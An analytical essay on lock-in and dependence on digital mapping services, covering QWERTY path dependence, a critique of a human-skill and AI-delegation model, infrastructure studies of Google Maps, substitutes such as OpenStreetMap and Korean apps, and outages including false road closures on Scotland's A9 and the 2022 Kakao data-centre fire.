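The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop his typewriter's metal typebars from jamming. The United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon had mechanisms that didn't jam in the same way, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY anyway.

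David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. A typewriter was now worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy it. Typists couldn't easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

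The typists' skill was therefore harder to change than the keyboard. David notes that the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to the rival Dvorak layout, but he doubted that many people would use it. Installing a second map app is about as easy as flicking that switch. But someone who can follow directions in one app can follow them in another, so ordinary drivers face much less retraining than typists did. A courier firm with software written for one company's maps would find it harder to switch, as typists did.

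QWERTY is an example of harmful lock-in only if it is worse than the alternatives. David cites wartime US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists on Dvorak would have paid for the training within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and other records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and describes QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, as efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

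The two critics also attack the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often run together:

- An early choice had lasting effects, but did no harm.
- An early choice turned out badly, though nobody could have known at the time.
- People are stuck with a worse option although a feasible way to get the better one exists, or existed when they chose.

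They accept that the first two are common. They think the third is rare, because anyone who knows about the better option can make money by getting people to move. They rework an example of Arthur's in which an early adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, though B becomes better once enough people adopt it. They treat A and B as two towns competing for firms. If 100 firms will eventually come, a landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and a landowner in town B up to 2,090. The landowner in town B can therefore outbid the one in town A, pay the first firms to come and recover the money from later rents. Arthur excludes this by assuming that nobody owns the technologies.

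This objection is strong for map apps because companies own them and can spend heavily to win users. In the example above, the rival's owner would have to compensate each early switcher for a loss of 4 a day, but only until a third of drivers had switched. It might fail if it could not earn the money back, or if the faulty app's owner spent as much to keep its users.

Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a move. If it exceeds the gain, they would say that staying put is efficient. That may be a sensible way to judge a market, but the country still has a faulty app that is expensive to leave. The theory shows how this can happen, not that it has happened in any navigation market, and the most famous example doesn't settle the matter either.

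### When skill and delegation feed each other

The tipping example assumes that a good rival exists. Where the fallback is people's own ability, using the service can wear the fallback away. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. $H$ is human skill, and $D$ is delegation, the share of tasks people hand to AI. Skill changes according to

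$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D.$$

The first half describes learning, which has overall speed $\alpha$. The factor $H + \varepsilon$ makes learning faster for people who already have some skill, and $\varepsilon$, which is 0.01, represents what complete beginners can pick up through teaching. The factor $1 - H$ slows progress near mastery. The factor $1 - D$ slows learning as people delegate more tasks, because they practise only the tasks they do themselves. The second half describes forgetting, which happens at rate $\beta$ and increases with both people's skill and the share of tasks they delegate.

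Delegation changes according to

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K - H)D(1 - D) + \delta D(1 - D)\bar{D}.$$

Here $K$ is the capability of the AI. People delegate more when $K$ exceeds their own skill, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they respond. The last term represents imitation, where $\bar{D}$ is the average level of delegation around them and $\delta$ is the strength of the social pressure. The factor $D(1 - D)$ keeps delegation between 0 and 1. Imitation can only increase delegation in this model, so nobody copies a neighbour who has given up the app, though real people presumably do.

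The equations have two stable end states when $K$ is below 1. People either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. A society drifts towards one state or the other depending on which side of the boundary between them it starts.

People become fully dependent through a feedback loop. They delegate a little because the AI is better than they are, so they practise less and get worse, which makes the AI look even better. A fault doesn't necessarily break the loop. When $H$ is close to zero, delegation keeps rising for any $K$ above zero, because even a bad AI is better than having no skill. In the switch-off condition, this means $F$ has fallen so low that a badly degraded service is still worth keeping.

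Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, repeating the simulation 50 times for each value of $K$. At each step, the AI had a 5% chance of being unavailable. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at $K = 0.85$, 0.162 at $K = 0.90$ and 0.045 at $K = 0.95$. They put the critical threshold, where skill drops most steeply, at about $K = 0.85$. It stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings. The "enrichment paradox" in the paper's title is that a slightly better AI can leave people far less skilled.

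In the equations, the skilled state stays stable until $K$ reaches 1, with no transition at 0.85. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that random fluctuations in the simulation push people over the boundary early.

People's initial skill and delegation seem to matter at least as much. The simulated people begin with skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. An AI with $K = 0.85$ is already better than they are, so they start delegating more from the first step. Even without randomness, the printed equations take this society to full dependence at the paper's baseline values ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$). A society that starts with skill of 0.95 and delegation of 0.02 keeps its skill with the same AI. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how skilled people are when the AI arrives, so a government couldn't use 0.85 as a general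 safety limit.

The value of $K$ for a map app is also unclear. Park and colleagues estimate it for chatbots by dividing their scores on four professional tests by human scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025. For choosing a route across a busy city, $K$ is presumably at least 1, since the app has live traffic data and the driver doesn't. The model's only stable end state is then full dependence. But choosing a route is a narrow skill, and Park and colleagues think that narrow tools, such as calculators, do much less damage. Their simulations include a setting for this, the "scope" of the AI, but it doesn't appear in the printed equations, so readers can't check how it works.

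In the simulations, people kept more skill when the AI was sometimes unavailable. At $K = 0.90$, final skill was 0.127 with an AI that never failed and 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues also tried making people do 20% of tasks without AI. This raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they describe as preserving 92% more capability. But skill started at about 0.8, so people still lost more than half of it. Even when people had to do 40% of tasks without AI, final skill was only 0.528. If the model is right, an occasional day without the app would be nowhere near enough to maintain skill.

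### How fast the skill comes back

Park and colleagues make the much bolder claim that after a collapse, "even complete removal of the AI cannot restore capability", and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. If that were true of navigation, a minister who switched off a faulty app would leave people without the app or the skill for the rest of their lives.

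Their own equation doesn't support this. Removing the AI from everyone means holding $D$ at 0, which eliminates forgetting and leaves

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H + \varepsilon)(1 - H).$$

This is always positive while $H$ is below 1, so skill rises from any starting level, including zero. The time it takes to go from $H_0$ to $H_1$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1 + \varepsilon)}\left[\ln\frac{H_1 + \varepsilon}{1 - H_1} - \ln\frac{H_0 + \varepsilon}{1 - H_0}\right].$$

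With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, going from no skill to 0.5 takes about $4.6/\alpha$. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 takes about $0.8/\alpha$.

The paper gives two recovery times that differ by a factor of about 25, and the shorter one is right. Its main text gives a timescale of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$, and its supplement puts the time to reach 0.5 from zero at about 2,000 units when $\alpha = 0.05$. The solution above gives about 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that people keep learning at their initial speed, but learning in this model speeds up as people gain skill. The main text also gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is almost exactly what the equation gives for people who start with skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

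Skill takes about as long to recover as it does to lose. With the baseline values, full delegation lowers skill from 0.8 to 0.1 in about 69 time units, and full practice brings it back to 0.8 in about the same time. At that rate, a society that lost its skill over a decade would need about another decade to regain it, which is a long time to go without good ambulance routes.

In the model, people stay trapped because they choose to keep delegating. Below the boundary, the AI is still better than they are, so they have no reason to practise and never start to recover their skill. A forced disconnection takes that choice away. If the app came back before people's skill had overtaken it, they would probably start delegating again, and the recovery would be temporary.

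A separate model supports this reading. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, also have skill that grows with practice and decays without it, but they compare two cases. When they fix the share $p$ of tasks that people delegate, skill always settles at a single level,

$$\frac{1 - p}{1 - p + \Delta p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the decay. With $\Delta = 2$, someone who delegates half of their tasks ends up at one third of full skill. Someone who delegates nothing ends up at full skill from any starting point above zero. Two competing end states appear only when people adjust $p$ according to whether they or the AI did better. A better AI then enlarges the range of starting points that lead to the low-skill state, and people's results can improve at first while their long-run results get worse than they would have been without AI. Huang and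 Vishnoi present this as a qualitative picture, and don't claim to have fitted it to real people.

How long a recovery would take in practice depends on $\alpha$, and Park and colleagues use three very different values for it.

| Where the value comes from | $\alpha$ | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.3 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance when estimating forgetting | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 92 | 17 |
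| Fit to school test scores | 0.013 | 352 | 64 |

The rows also use different time units. The first uses sessions, weeks or months, the second uses abstract steps, and the third presumably uses years. If the third row's unit is years, recovery from zero would take centuries because $\alpha$ is so small. If the first row's unit is weeks, a person with no skill would become a half-competent hospital specialist in about five weeks. Neither figure is a believable forecast for drivers.

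Teaching also speeds recovery. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the paper's recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. Park and colleagues conclude that governments should protect training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. This advice holds up even though the claim of irreversibility doesn't, because a country that still has a few good dispatchers and a school to train more can recover faster than one where everyone has to start from nothing.

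### What the model was fitted to

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate $\beta$ from studies of students, doctors, GPS users and pilots. For each group they take one percentage decline and one length of time, and calculate

$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1 - \text{decline})}{t}.$$

A 21% decline over 12 weeks, for example, gives a rate of 0.02 a week. Because the rate is calculated from that data point, the curve must pass through it. Park and colleagues admit that fits of this kind have no degrees of freedom. They argue that fitting four fields with the same equations is still informative, but any formula with one adjustable rate would fit them equally well.

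The calculation also omits learning and assumes that skill only decays, so it can't test the part of the equation that produces the two end states. Including learning changes the result a great deal. With $\alpha = 1$, as in these estimates, and $\beta = 0.02$, the skill of a doctor who delegated 90% of the work would stop falling at about 0.82.

Two of the model's estimates of skill loss are based on figures that don't measure how much skill people lost. The GPS estimate is based on a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of the device and their spatial memory. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together across a group of people, and it can be strong even if everyone's memory changes very little. Park and colleagues turn it into a 30% loss over three years without showing how. For pilots, 38% failed certain tasks, and the model uses this as a 38% loss of skill in the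 average pilot. But a failure rate doesn't show how much skill the average pilot lost. If a hundred pilots each got slightly worse, 38 of them might drop below the pass mark, or none might.

Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fit the skill equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and report that it explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. Two simpler kinds of model fit slightly better but use 16 and 30 parameters, so a standard penalty for complexity favours theirs. But an equation for change over time also needs a starting score for each country, and the three parameters don't include these. If the starting scores came from the data, the comparison is unfair to the simpler models, which are penalised for fitting each country's level.

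Internet adoption is also a weak measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate, and much else happened in schools during those years. The average mathematics score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. About 60% of the fall came in the last four years, which included the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish the cause. They also write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

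That concession is fair about the threshold and perhaps generous about the decay rates. It also leaves out how long a country would need to rebuild its fallback, which is the number a minister would most want. Nobody can say whether that would take weeks or years, because none of the estimates for the four fields uses a measurement of people relearning a skill after the tool has gone.

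## How mapping services became infrastructure

The models start with a service that people already rely on. Sociologists have studied the earlier stage, when something useful becomes infrastructure, meaning a service that supports other activities and that users notice mainly when it fails. Many of them use a definition from a study of software for worm biologists.

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied the Worm Community System, a digital library for about 1,400 scientists researching the worm *C. elegans*. They interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most hadn't signed on, and many used the early web instead. Few people needed the system, and it didn't become the infrastructure its designers had intended.

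Star and Ruhleder argue that something becomes infrastructure only for particular people, once they organise their work around it. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook but not to a plumber, whose job is to work on it. Star and Ruhleder therefore ask *when* something is infrastructure rather than what is.

### Eight criteria

Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, and a mapping app has all of them to some degree:

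- Embeddedness: it sits inside other technologies and arrangements. Taxi and delivery apps contain maps, and so do many car dashboards.
- Transparency: people don't have to reassemble it for each task. A driver types an address without thinking about road data or satellites.
- Reach: it extends beyond a single event or place. The same app works in most countries.
- Learned as part of membership: newcomers pick it up as they join a group, while outsiders have to study it. A new courier learns the firm's app on the first shift.
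- Links with conventions of practice: it shapes people's habits, and their habits shape it. Star and Ruhleder's example is the QWERTY keyboard and the typists who learned it. With maps, people now send a pin where they once gave directions.
- Embodiment of standards: it plugs into other tools in a standard way. Programming interfaces do this for maps.
- Built on an installed base: it grows on top of what was there before and inherits its weaknesses. Optical fibres run along old railway lines, and Google's first maps came from other organisations.
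- Visible upon breakdown: people notice it when it stops working.

The last property describes outages better than malfunctions. Star and Ruhleder's examples are a server that is down, a washed-out bridge and a power cut. But a faulty service, like the map of the A9, can go unnoticed just when someone needs to examine it.

The criteria can also identify a service that would be difficult to remove, but they don't measure how difficult. Whether a service is infrastructure also depends on who is using it, so the question of whether the country depends on an app is likely to have more than one answer. The same app can be essential to a courier firm, a convenience to a commuter who knows the way, and a nuisance to someone who lives on the U163.

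### From a website to a supplier

Google launched Maps as a website in February 2005, with maps from the US Census Bureau and companies such as Navteq. In June it released a programming interface, or API, which lets other developers put Google's map in their own websites and apps and add data to it. In *Google Maps as Cartographic Infrastructure*, which draws on press reports and statements by Google's staff, Plantin (2018) calls the API a de facto standard for online maps because so many applications came to use it.

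Some of these uses would have been hard to foresee. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, people took radiation readings with Geiger counters or copied figures from official websites and put them on online maps, as Plantin describes in *The politics of mapping platforms*. If someone had switched off Google's map service at the time, any radiation map that used it would have stopped working too.

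Google reduced its reliance on outside suppliers as other companies came to depend on its maps. It began photographing streets in 2007, and in 2008 it started Ground Truth, a project that extracts street names and traffic signs from the photographs. Its engineers compared the change to a video rental business becoming a film studio. Plantin also describes a feedback loop, much like the one in Arthur's model, in which an accurate map attracts users, whose phones and corrections make it more accurate.

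The map needs constant maintenance. Google employs people to check the corrections that users suggest and to read photographs that its software can't decipher. Its engineers call this combination of software and human work "algorithms and elbow grease". Drivers also help without noticing, because a phone moving along a road confirms that the road exists. If a country shut off the app for a year, it would presumably lose its traffic data, and the map itself would go out of date.

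Google's mapping interface was free at first. Google began charging heavy users in 2012, and since 2018 it has required businesses to have a billing account. By then some of them had no obvious alternative. The taxi company Uber said in its 2019 share prospectus that it had paid Google $58 million for maps over three years and didn't believe any alternative could cover all its markets. Companies tend to state risks strongly in a prospectus, since investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Even so, a small courier firm would presumably find it harder to leave Google than Uber would, since Uber was large and had its own mapping engineers.

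Google's new three-dimensional navigation display also works in cars with CarPlay or Android Auto, which put phone apps on the dashboard screen, according to WTOP News.

*Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook* (Plantin, Lagoze and colleagues, 2018) combines the study of infrastructure with the study of platforms, which are products that outsiders can build on. The two fields had developed separately. In an article of his own, Plantin uses both to describe Google Maps as a hybrid that has the scale and social role of infrastructure but exists to make a profit, has no public oversight and follows standards set by Google alone. The point about oversight no longer fully holds in the EU, which placed Google Maps under its rules for very large platforms in 2023.

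Having one owner makes the service easier to switch off but also means nobody else has a duty to provide a replacement. A national mapping agency such as Britain's Ordnance Survey has a public mandate to keep its maps up to date, but that mandate doesn't require it to offer live directions on everyone's phone.

### One taxi ride

Companies build their apps differently, but an ordinary ride could use a map service at eight points.

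| Moment | What the map service supplies | What could do the job instead |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger opens the app | A map and the nearest address | The passenger states the address |
| The passenger enters a destination | Matching places and their coordinates | A street index, or a driver who knows the place |
| The app quotes a fare | Distance and expected travel time | A taximeter |
| The company chooses a driver | Travel times for the cars nearby | A dispatcher with a radio, or a taxi rank |
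| The driver heads to the pickup | Directions | Local knowledge or a street atlas |
| The passenger waits | The car's position and arrival time | A phone call |
| The driver takes the passenger | Directions that change with the traffic | Local knowledge and radio traffic news |
| The ride ends | A record of the route, for disputes over the fare | The taximeter reading |

All the substitutes in the table are older than the smartphone, but a firm that started with an app may have none of them, including taximeters, dispatchers and a phone number for customers to call. It could add any one of these within days, but it would need most of them at once.

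If the mapping service failed, a taxi firm's most serious problem would be choosing a driver, because no ride can start without one. Its software could fall back on straight-line distance, which needs only the positions of the phones. It would sometimes send a car from the wrong side of a river, but passengers would still get taxis. Parcel deliveries would be harder to keep running this way, because the software also has to put perhaps a hundred stops in a sensible order.

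London's black cabs show that a city can keep a fallback in daily use. Drivers must memorise thousands of streets to get a licence, the cabs have meters, and passengers can hail them in the street. If every map app in London failed, people could still take black cabs, but there wouldn't be nearly enough for everyone who now books rides by phone.

Emergency services may depend less on consumer apps than the example of stranded ambulances suggests, because their control rooms generally use dispatch software with its own maps. In Britain, they can use Ordnance Survey's data. If a minister switched off only consumer apps, ambulances might lose more time to traffic caused by confused drivers than to missing directions. It is unclear how many crews also use consumer apps on their phones.

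### When the older means never worked

Finding your way before mapping services could be harder than lists of lost fallbacks can make it seem. In Scientific American's *Your Brain on Google Maps*, the technology scholar Zeynep Tufekci describes growing up in Istanbul, where people rarely used street names and the houses on a street might be numbered 1, 4, 2, 6, 5. They found their way by heading for a landmark and asking people there. In American suburbs there was often nobody outside to ask, and she got lost all the time until Google Maps arrived. She still uses it almost every day in the small town where she has lived for many years.

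People like Tufekci navigated poorly before the app existed, so their dependence on it doesn't mean their skills have decayed. Tufekci believes her sense of direction has improved somewhat because she now goes to more places. That is one person's impression, but it conflicts with models in which using a tool can only weaken the skill. Because some people navigate poorly without the app, a return to signs and local knowledge would hurt them far more than others.

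Poor alternatives draw people to AI assistants too. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) traces how chatbots have become a kind of mental-health infrastructure. People start using them because they can't get care elsewhere, and the conversations become more intimate. Design choices meant to keep users engaged then deepen their reliance, and users continue even though they recognise the risks. Switching off a faulty chatbot would return them to the same shortage of care, so a fallback would have to include care they never had. *Beyond Tools* (2025) applies a similar idea to schools and universities, where generative AI may become part of the "epistemic infrastructure", the channels through which people create, share and check knowledge.

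In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) created a small breakdown to test the idea that breakdowns reveal infrastructure. Ten people in South Korea, six of them students, gave up chatbots for four working days and kept diaries. They described social pressure to use the tools as well as personal habit. One thought that people who abstain only harm themselves, and another said his professor had told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. Oh and colleagues conclude that chatbots have become an implicit infrastructure for office and academic work.

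The study's participants already used chatbots heavily, so it can't show how common this is. They also stopped while others kept using chatbots, which put them at a disadvantage they wouldn't have if everyone stopped.

Google is now adding an assistant to a map that already has a vast number of users. Ask Maps draws on records of more than 300 million places and on reviews from more than 500 million contributors, according to WTOP News, and Google's *Ask Maps is coming to Europe* (2026) announced its extension to the continent in November. The existing users and data give it a head start over an assistant that has to find its own. People still may not use it much, since the biologists Star and Ruhleder studied liked their new system but mostly didn't use it.

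### Radical monopoly

The professor's advice is a small example of what the social critic Ivan Illich called a radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). In a radical monopoly, a type of product crowds out the ways people used to meet a need for themselves. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand controls a market, but someone who finds only that brand of soft drink on sale can still drink water. Illich wrote that cars had shaped Los Angeles so thoroughly that it was practically impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle, a problem that more competition between carmakers would not have solved.

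Navigation apps fit this description only partly. Nobody has rebuilt cities to require them. Roads still have signs, most houses have numbers, and a lost driver can stop and ask for directions. Someone who deletes the app will waste time and take wrong turns, whereas a person in Los Angeles who gives up their car may also lose their job.

A courier who works through an app is closer to Illich's pedestrian. The app hands out the jobs and may set deadlines on the assumption that everyone has live directions. A courier who used a paper map would fall behind and might lose the work. Here the radical monopoly comes from how companies organise the job. They could change this by allowing more time per delivery, which would be expensive but much quicker than rebuilding Los Angeles for pedestrians.

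Illich's distinction also applies to two of the things a minister might do. Withdrawing Google Maps removes one brand, which raises the ordinary monopoly question of whether anyone else sells the same thing. If the minister shuts down all electronic navigation, the whole type of product is gone, and it matters whether people can still manage without it.

*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025), a paper on how societies might use less digital technology, describes "ratchet effects", in which a society adopts a technique and then cannot easily abandon it. In their account, digital networks make more complex societies possible, and those societies then need the networks. They argue that individuals can do little about this alone, and they want methods and tools that help people detach from digital habits and infrastructure. But their literature search kept only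 15 articles and excluded any that took economic growth or the present course of computing for granted, so it will have found many reasons why digital services are hard to undo but few cases where it was easy.

### Substitutes and the parts they share

| Substitute | What it does without | What it still shares with Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Google's maps, downloaded in advance | The mobile network | Google's map data; satellites |
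| Waze | The Google Maps app | The owner; satellites; the mobile network |
| Apple Maps | Google's app and servers | Satellites; the mobile network; possibly some data on road closures |
| An app with downloaded OpenStreetMap data | Google's map; the mobile network | Satellites |
| A South Korean app such as Naver Map | Google's map and servers | Satellites; the mobile network; on many phones, Google's Android software |
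| A road atlas | Everything electronic | Nothing electronic |

OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers have been making since the mid-2000s. Anyone may copy it, so an app can work from a copy on the phone even if Google and the app's own maker are both offline. The driver gets a map and a route, but usually no live traffic. This is probably the cheapest fallback a country could have for a faulty commercial app, provided people download the map beforehand.

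Free data also spreads errors. In August 2018 several apps, including Snapchat and New York's Citi Bike, showed New York City under an antisemitic name because they all used maps from one supplier, Mapbox, which had taken in a vandalised entry from OpenStreetMap. OpenStreetMap's volunteers had already corrected the original entry, so a separate copy of the data might or might not have contained the error, depending on when it was made.

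South Korea is the best evidence that a rich country can do without Google's map. Koreans mostly use domestic services such as Naver Map and KakaoMap, partly because the government refused for years to let Google take detailed map data abroad, citing national security. Taxis and couriers worked even though Google Maps couldn't give full driving directions there. However, the domestic apps are the same type of product, and Koreans can depend on them just as heavily, as they found in 2022 when a data-centre fire shut down Kakao's map and taxi services together.

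Korea also had years to develop its own apps. A country that has to find a substitute quickly might fare more like Apple, which replaced Google's map with its own on the iPhone in 2012. The first version had so many errors that Apple's chief executive apologised and suggested that customers use competitors' products while it was improved. *Commons for the Cartography* stresses how much knowledge and money it takes to make a good map from scratch, and Apple struggled despite having plenty of both. Plantin reports that several other companies have since invested in their own maps, partly for self-driving cars, by collecting data from drivers, sending out camera cars or buying existing databases, and each one that succeeds gives governments another possible provider.

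These providers are less independent in the infrastructure beneath their maps. Modern phones can usually receive signals from several countries' satellites, so they can cope with the loss of one system. But the systems use similar or neighbouring radio frequencies, so a jammer can block them all in one area. Technology companies also own more and more of the network. Plantin (2020), in *Platform Logic and the Infrastructural Power of Tech Giants*, points to investments by Alphabet, Facebook and Microsoft in data centres and undersea cables. Two map companies with different owners, data and engineers could still rent computers in the same data centre. Users can't see this from the apps, and a government would have to ask the companies to find out.

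### How much a society would lose

Plantin writes that contemporary societies "could hardly function anymore" without the service that Google Maps provides. South Korea is a counterexample if he means Google's own product, and his evidence doesn't settle the question if he means electronic maps in general. He documents how other services came to use Google's map, so a breakdown would disrupt them, but he doesn't measure that disruption or study anyone's experience of a breakdown.

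The taxi ride example has the same limitation. Without its eight uses of a map service, the ride might take five minutes longer or might not happen at all, and we can't tell which by counting the uses. The outcome depends on how many passengers would phone a local firm, how many drivers know the city and how quickly a company could put dispatchers back on the radio. Researchers can observe those things only when the service stops.

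## Unplanned faults and outages

Services sometimes stop by accident, leaving their users to manage without them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the cause is outside the researchers' control and they can observe what people do. These accidents are an imperfect stand-in for a deliberate disconnection. Most are over within hours, so they show the early disruption but little of the adaptation that would follow. People also expect the service back, so they may just wait. And nobody has to decide to stop the service, unlike in Moscow, where officials ordered cuts to the mobile internet.

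A malfunction shows who notices a fault, how long a correction takes and whether anyone considers switching the service off. It provides little evidence about life without the service, because the service keeps running.

### False closures in Perthshire

The timing of the Perthshire fault is relevant to whether people stop a faulty system too late. The false closures on the A9 started diverting drivers on Friday 18 September 2026. Transport Scotland warned drivers the next day that Google's alternative route was unsuitable, according to Clubic. At about 7.50 on Monday morning, Joanne Boyne, who lives beside the U163, still found three cars on the A9 waiting to turn onto her road. Clubic gives no date for Google's fix, and users were still reporting problems in the area days after Google announced it.

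The road authority had the facts for more than a day while the diversions continued, but it couldn't edit the map as Google could. Google's statement gave no dates, so we don't know when it first heard about the closures and can't tell whether it was slow to learn of the fault or slow to fix it.

Google's own data may have contained evidence of the error. Some drivers presumably ignored the app and stayed on the A9, and their phones would have shown traffic moving normally on a road that the map marked as closed. But phone data can also be misleading, which is a reason not to let it overrule a closure automatically. In 2020, an artist in Germany used 99 phones to create a false traffic jam on Google Maps (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*).

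Residents most feared that an ambulance or fire engine couldn't get through. Some vehicles also drove at up to 65 km/h on the narrow lane. Clubic mentions no emergency that weekend, so the fault may have done so little damage partly by luck.

Neither Clubic nor deCourville mentions anyone proposing to turn off Google's routing. That isn't surprising, since deleting the false closures was enough. Turning off directions across Scotland would have made life harder for many drivers in order to help three villages.

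A correction doesn't always last, though. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reported that Google Maps had earlier wrongly shown the A9 as closed farther south, during construction of the Cross Tay Link Road, which opened in 2025. The app sent drivers through villages such as Almondbank. The council and residents contacted Google many times, and each time the road would appear as open, then go back to closed within a couple of days. One man whose parents live in Almondbank said this had gone on for at least a month.

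Google didn't tell the newspaper what had caused the error, but said it had fixed it. One guess is that the locations of phones on the new road didn't match the old line on the map, because the builders were moving the carriageway at the time. Some automatic process or outside feed evidently kept undoing the correction. If a minister had demanded a fix, Google could have complied and the fault could still have returned within days.

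Drivers also have little reason to be suspicious when an app sends them down a country lane. In a February survey for the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 54% of drivers said they had been diverted onto rural roads because of congestion on bigger ones. Lancefield reports in *Drivers told to consider ignoring sat nav directions* that the charity wants people to question such diversions, noting that rural roads had 60% of Britain's road deaths in 2024 but only 45% of the traffic. Those figures cover rural roads in general and don't measure the danger of the diversions, but they do suggest that a fault which moves traffic onto small roads could cause deaths without anyone noticing a pattern.

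### When a company turned the traffic data off

A month before the trouble in Perthshire, Trimble had a similar fault and did switch something off. The company makes navigation software for lorry fleets, including the CoPilot app. On 14 August 2026, an update from its outside traffic supplier introduced false closures and speeds of zero on express and reversible motorway lanes in big North American cities. IsDown's *North America Live Traffic Outage* (2026) reproduces the messages Trimble sent its customers.

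Trimble disabled live traffic data across North America, saying this would prevent unsafe routes. CoPilot kept giving directions without adjusting them for traffic. Meanwhile, the supplier rolled back its update, and Trimble turned the live data back on after about 6.6 hours.

This was a real disconnection, though the company chose it and it affected only one layer. It also went well beyond the fault, because drivers lost accurate warnings along with the false ones. Trimble evidently thought this was better than leaving the bad data in place. Under the switch-off condition, ordinary routing was a good enough fallback that a fairly modest fault justified the stop.

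The switch didn't reach every lorry at once. Trimble told drivers having problems mid-route to restart the app, because it might still be using stored data. A country that switched off a faulty map would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since some phones would keep the bad data until their owners acted.

Trimble's fault affected major cities and paying customers, who could be expected to complain quickly, whereas Google's affected one stretch of road, so it would be unfair to conclude that Trimble is careful and Google isn't. The cases do show that a company with a fallback ready can make this decision in an afternoon. We can't check whether Trimble's decision was right, because its messages don't include how much time or fuel its customers lost.

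### A morning without live traffic

Google lost its live traffic data by accident in July 2026. According to the status page for its developer platform, which other companies build on, the incident lasted 9 hours and 23 minutes, from 22:38 Pacific time on Sunday 26 July to 08:01 on Monday (Google, 2026). In Germany, that was from 07:38 to 17:01 on Monday, most of a working day.

Reports disagreed about whether the failure affected route calculation. Siddiqui tried Google's own app on two phones and a desktop browser, and found that the traffic colours came back once he asked for a route. mobiFlip's *Google Maps meldet Störung bei Live-Verkehrsdaten* reported that the failure could affect route calculations as well as the display.

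Both were probably right, because they were describing different products. mobiFlip was relaying Google's status report, according to which live traffic was unavailable for direction calculations on the developer platform. Siddiqui tested the consumer app, and must have done so before the repair, because his article appeared about three hours before the incident ended. Android Authority also found that the consumer app still seemed to have the traffic data and would show it during routing. This evidence suggests that apps built on Google's platform could still calculate routes but without live traffic, while Google's own app mostly lost the overview map. Siddiqui's test shows that the consumer app still had traffic information for its routes, but not that it chose them exactly as usual.

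The consumer app may also have taken longer to recover. Google's statement about its fix appeared on Tuesday 28 July, more than a day after the developer platform recovered.

According to the status report, Google saw no increase in errors or response delays during the outage. When software built on the platform, such as a taxi company's, requested a travel time, it still got an answer at the normal speed, but the answer left out the morning's jams. The software would have had no obvious reason to raise an alarm, and it could have quoted a fare or picked a driver based on a bad estimate.

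Google posted its first notice at 02:36, almost four hours after the time it later gave for the start of the incident. Until then, any developer who noticed strange travel times had no official explanation.

The platform kept giving directions without live traffic data for most of a working day. Nobody has published a count of the delays this caused, so we can't use the incident to measure how much that data helps.

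Longer disruptions are rare. Google gives durations for 12 incidents on the same platform between September 2025 and July 2026. Half lasted six hours or less, and only two lasted more than a day. The longest lasted 36 hours in February 2026, when some services that look up addresses, places and roads were slow and returned more errors than usual. Many of the 12 were partial failures like this one. A courier firm could get through almost all of them by retrying its requests, phoning a few customers and finishing late.

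### The Kakao fire

South Korea had a much bigger outage on Saturday 15 October 2022, when a battery caught fire in the basement of a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The operator cut the power while firefighters worked, and about 32,000 of Kakao's servers went down. Kakao's messaging, map, taxi and payment services all stopped working. Its messaging app, KakaoTalk, had about 47 million monthly users in a country of under 52 million people.

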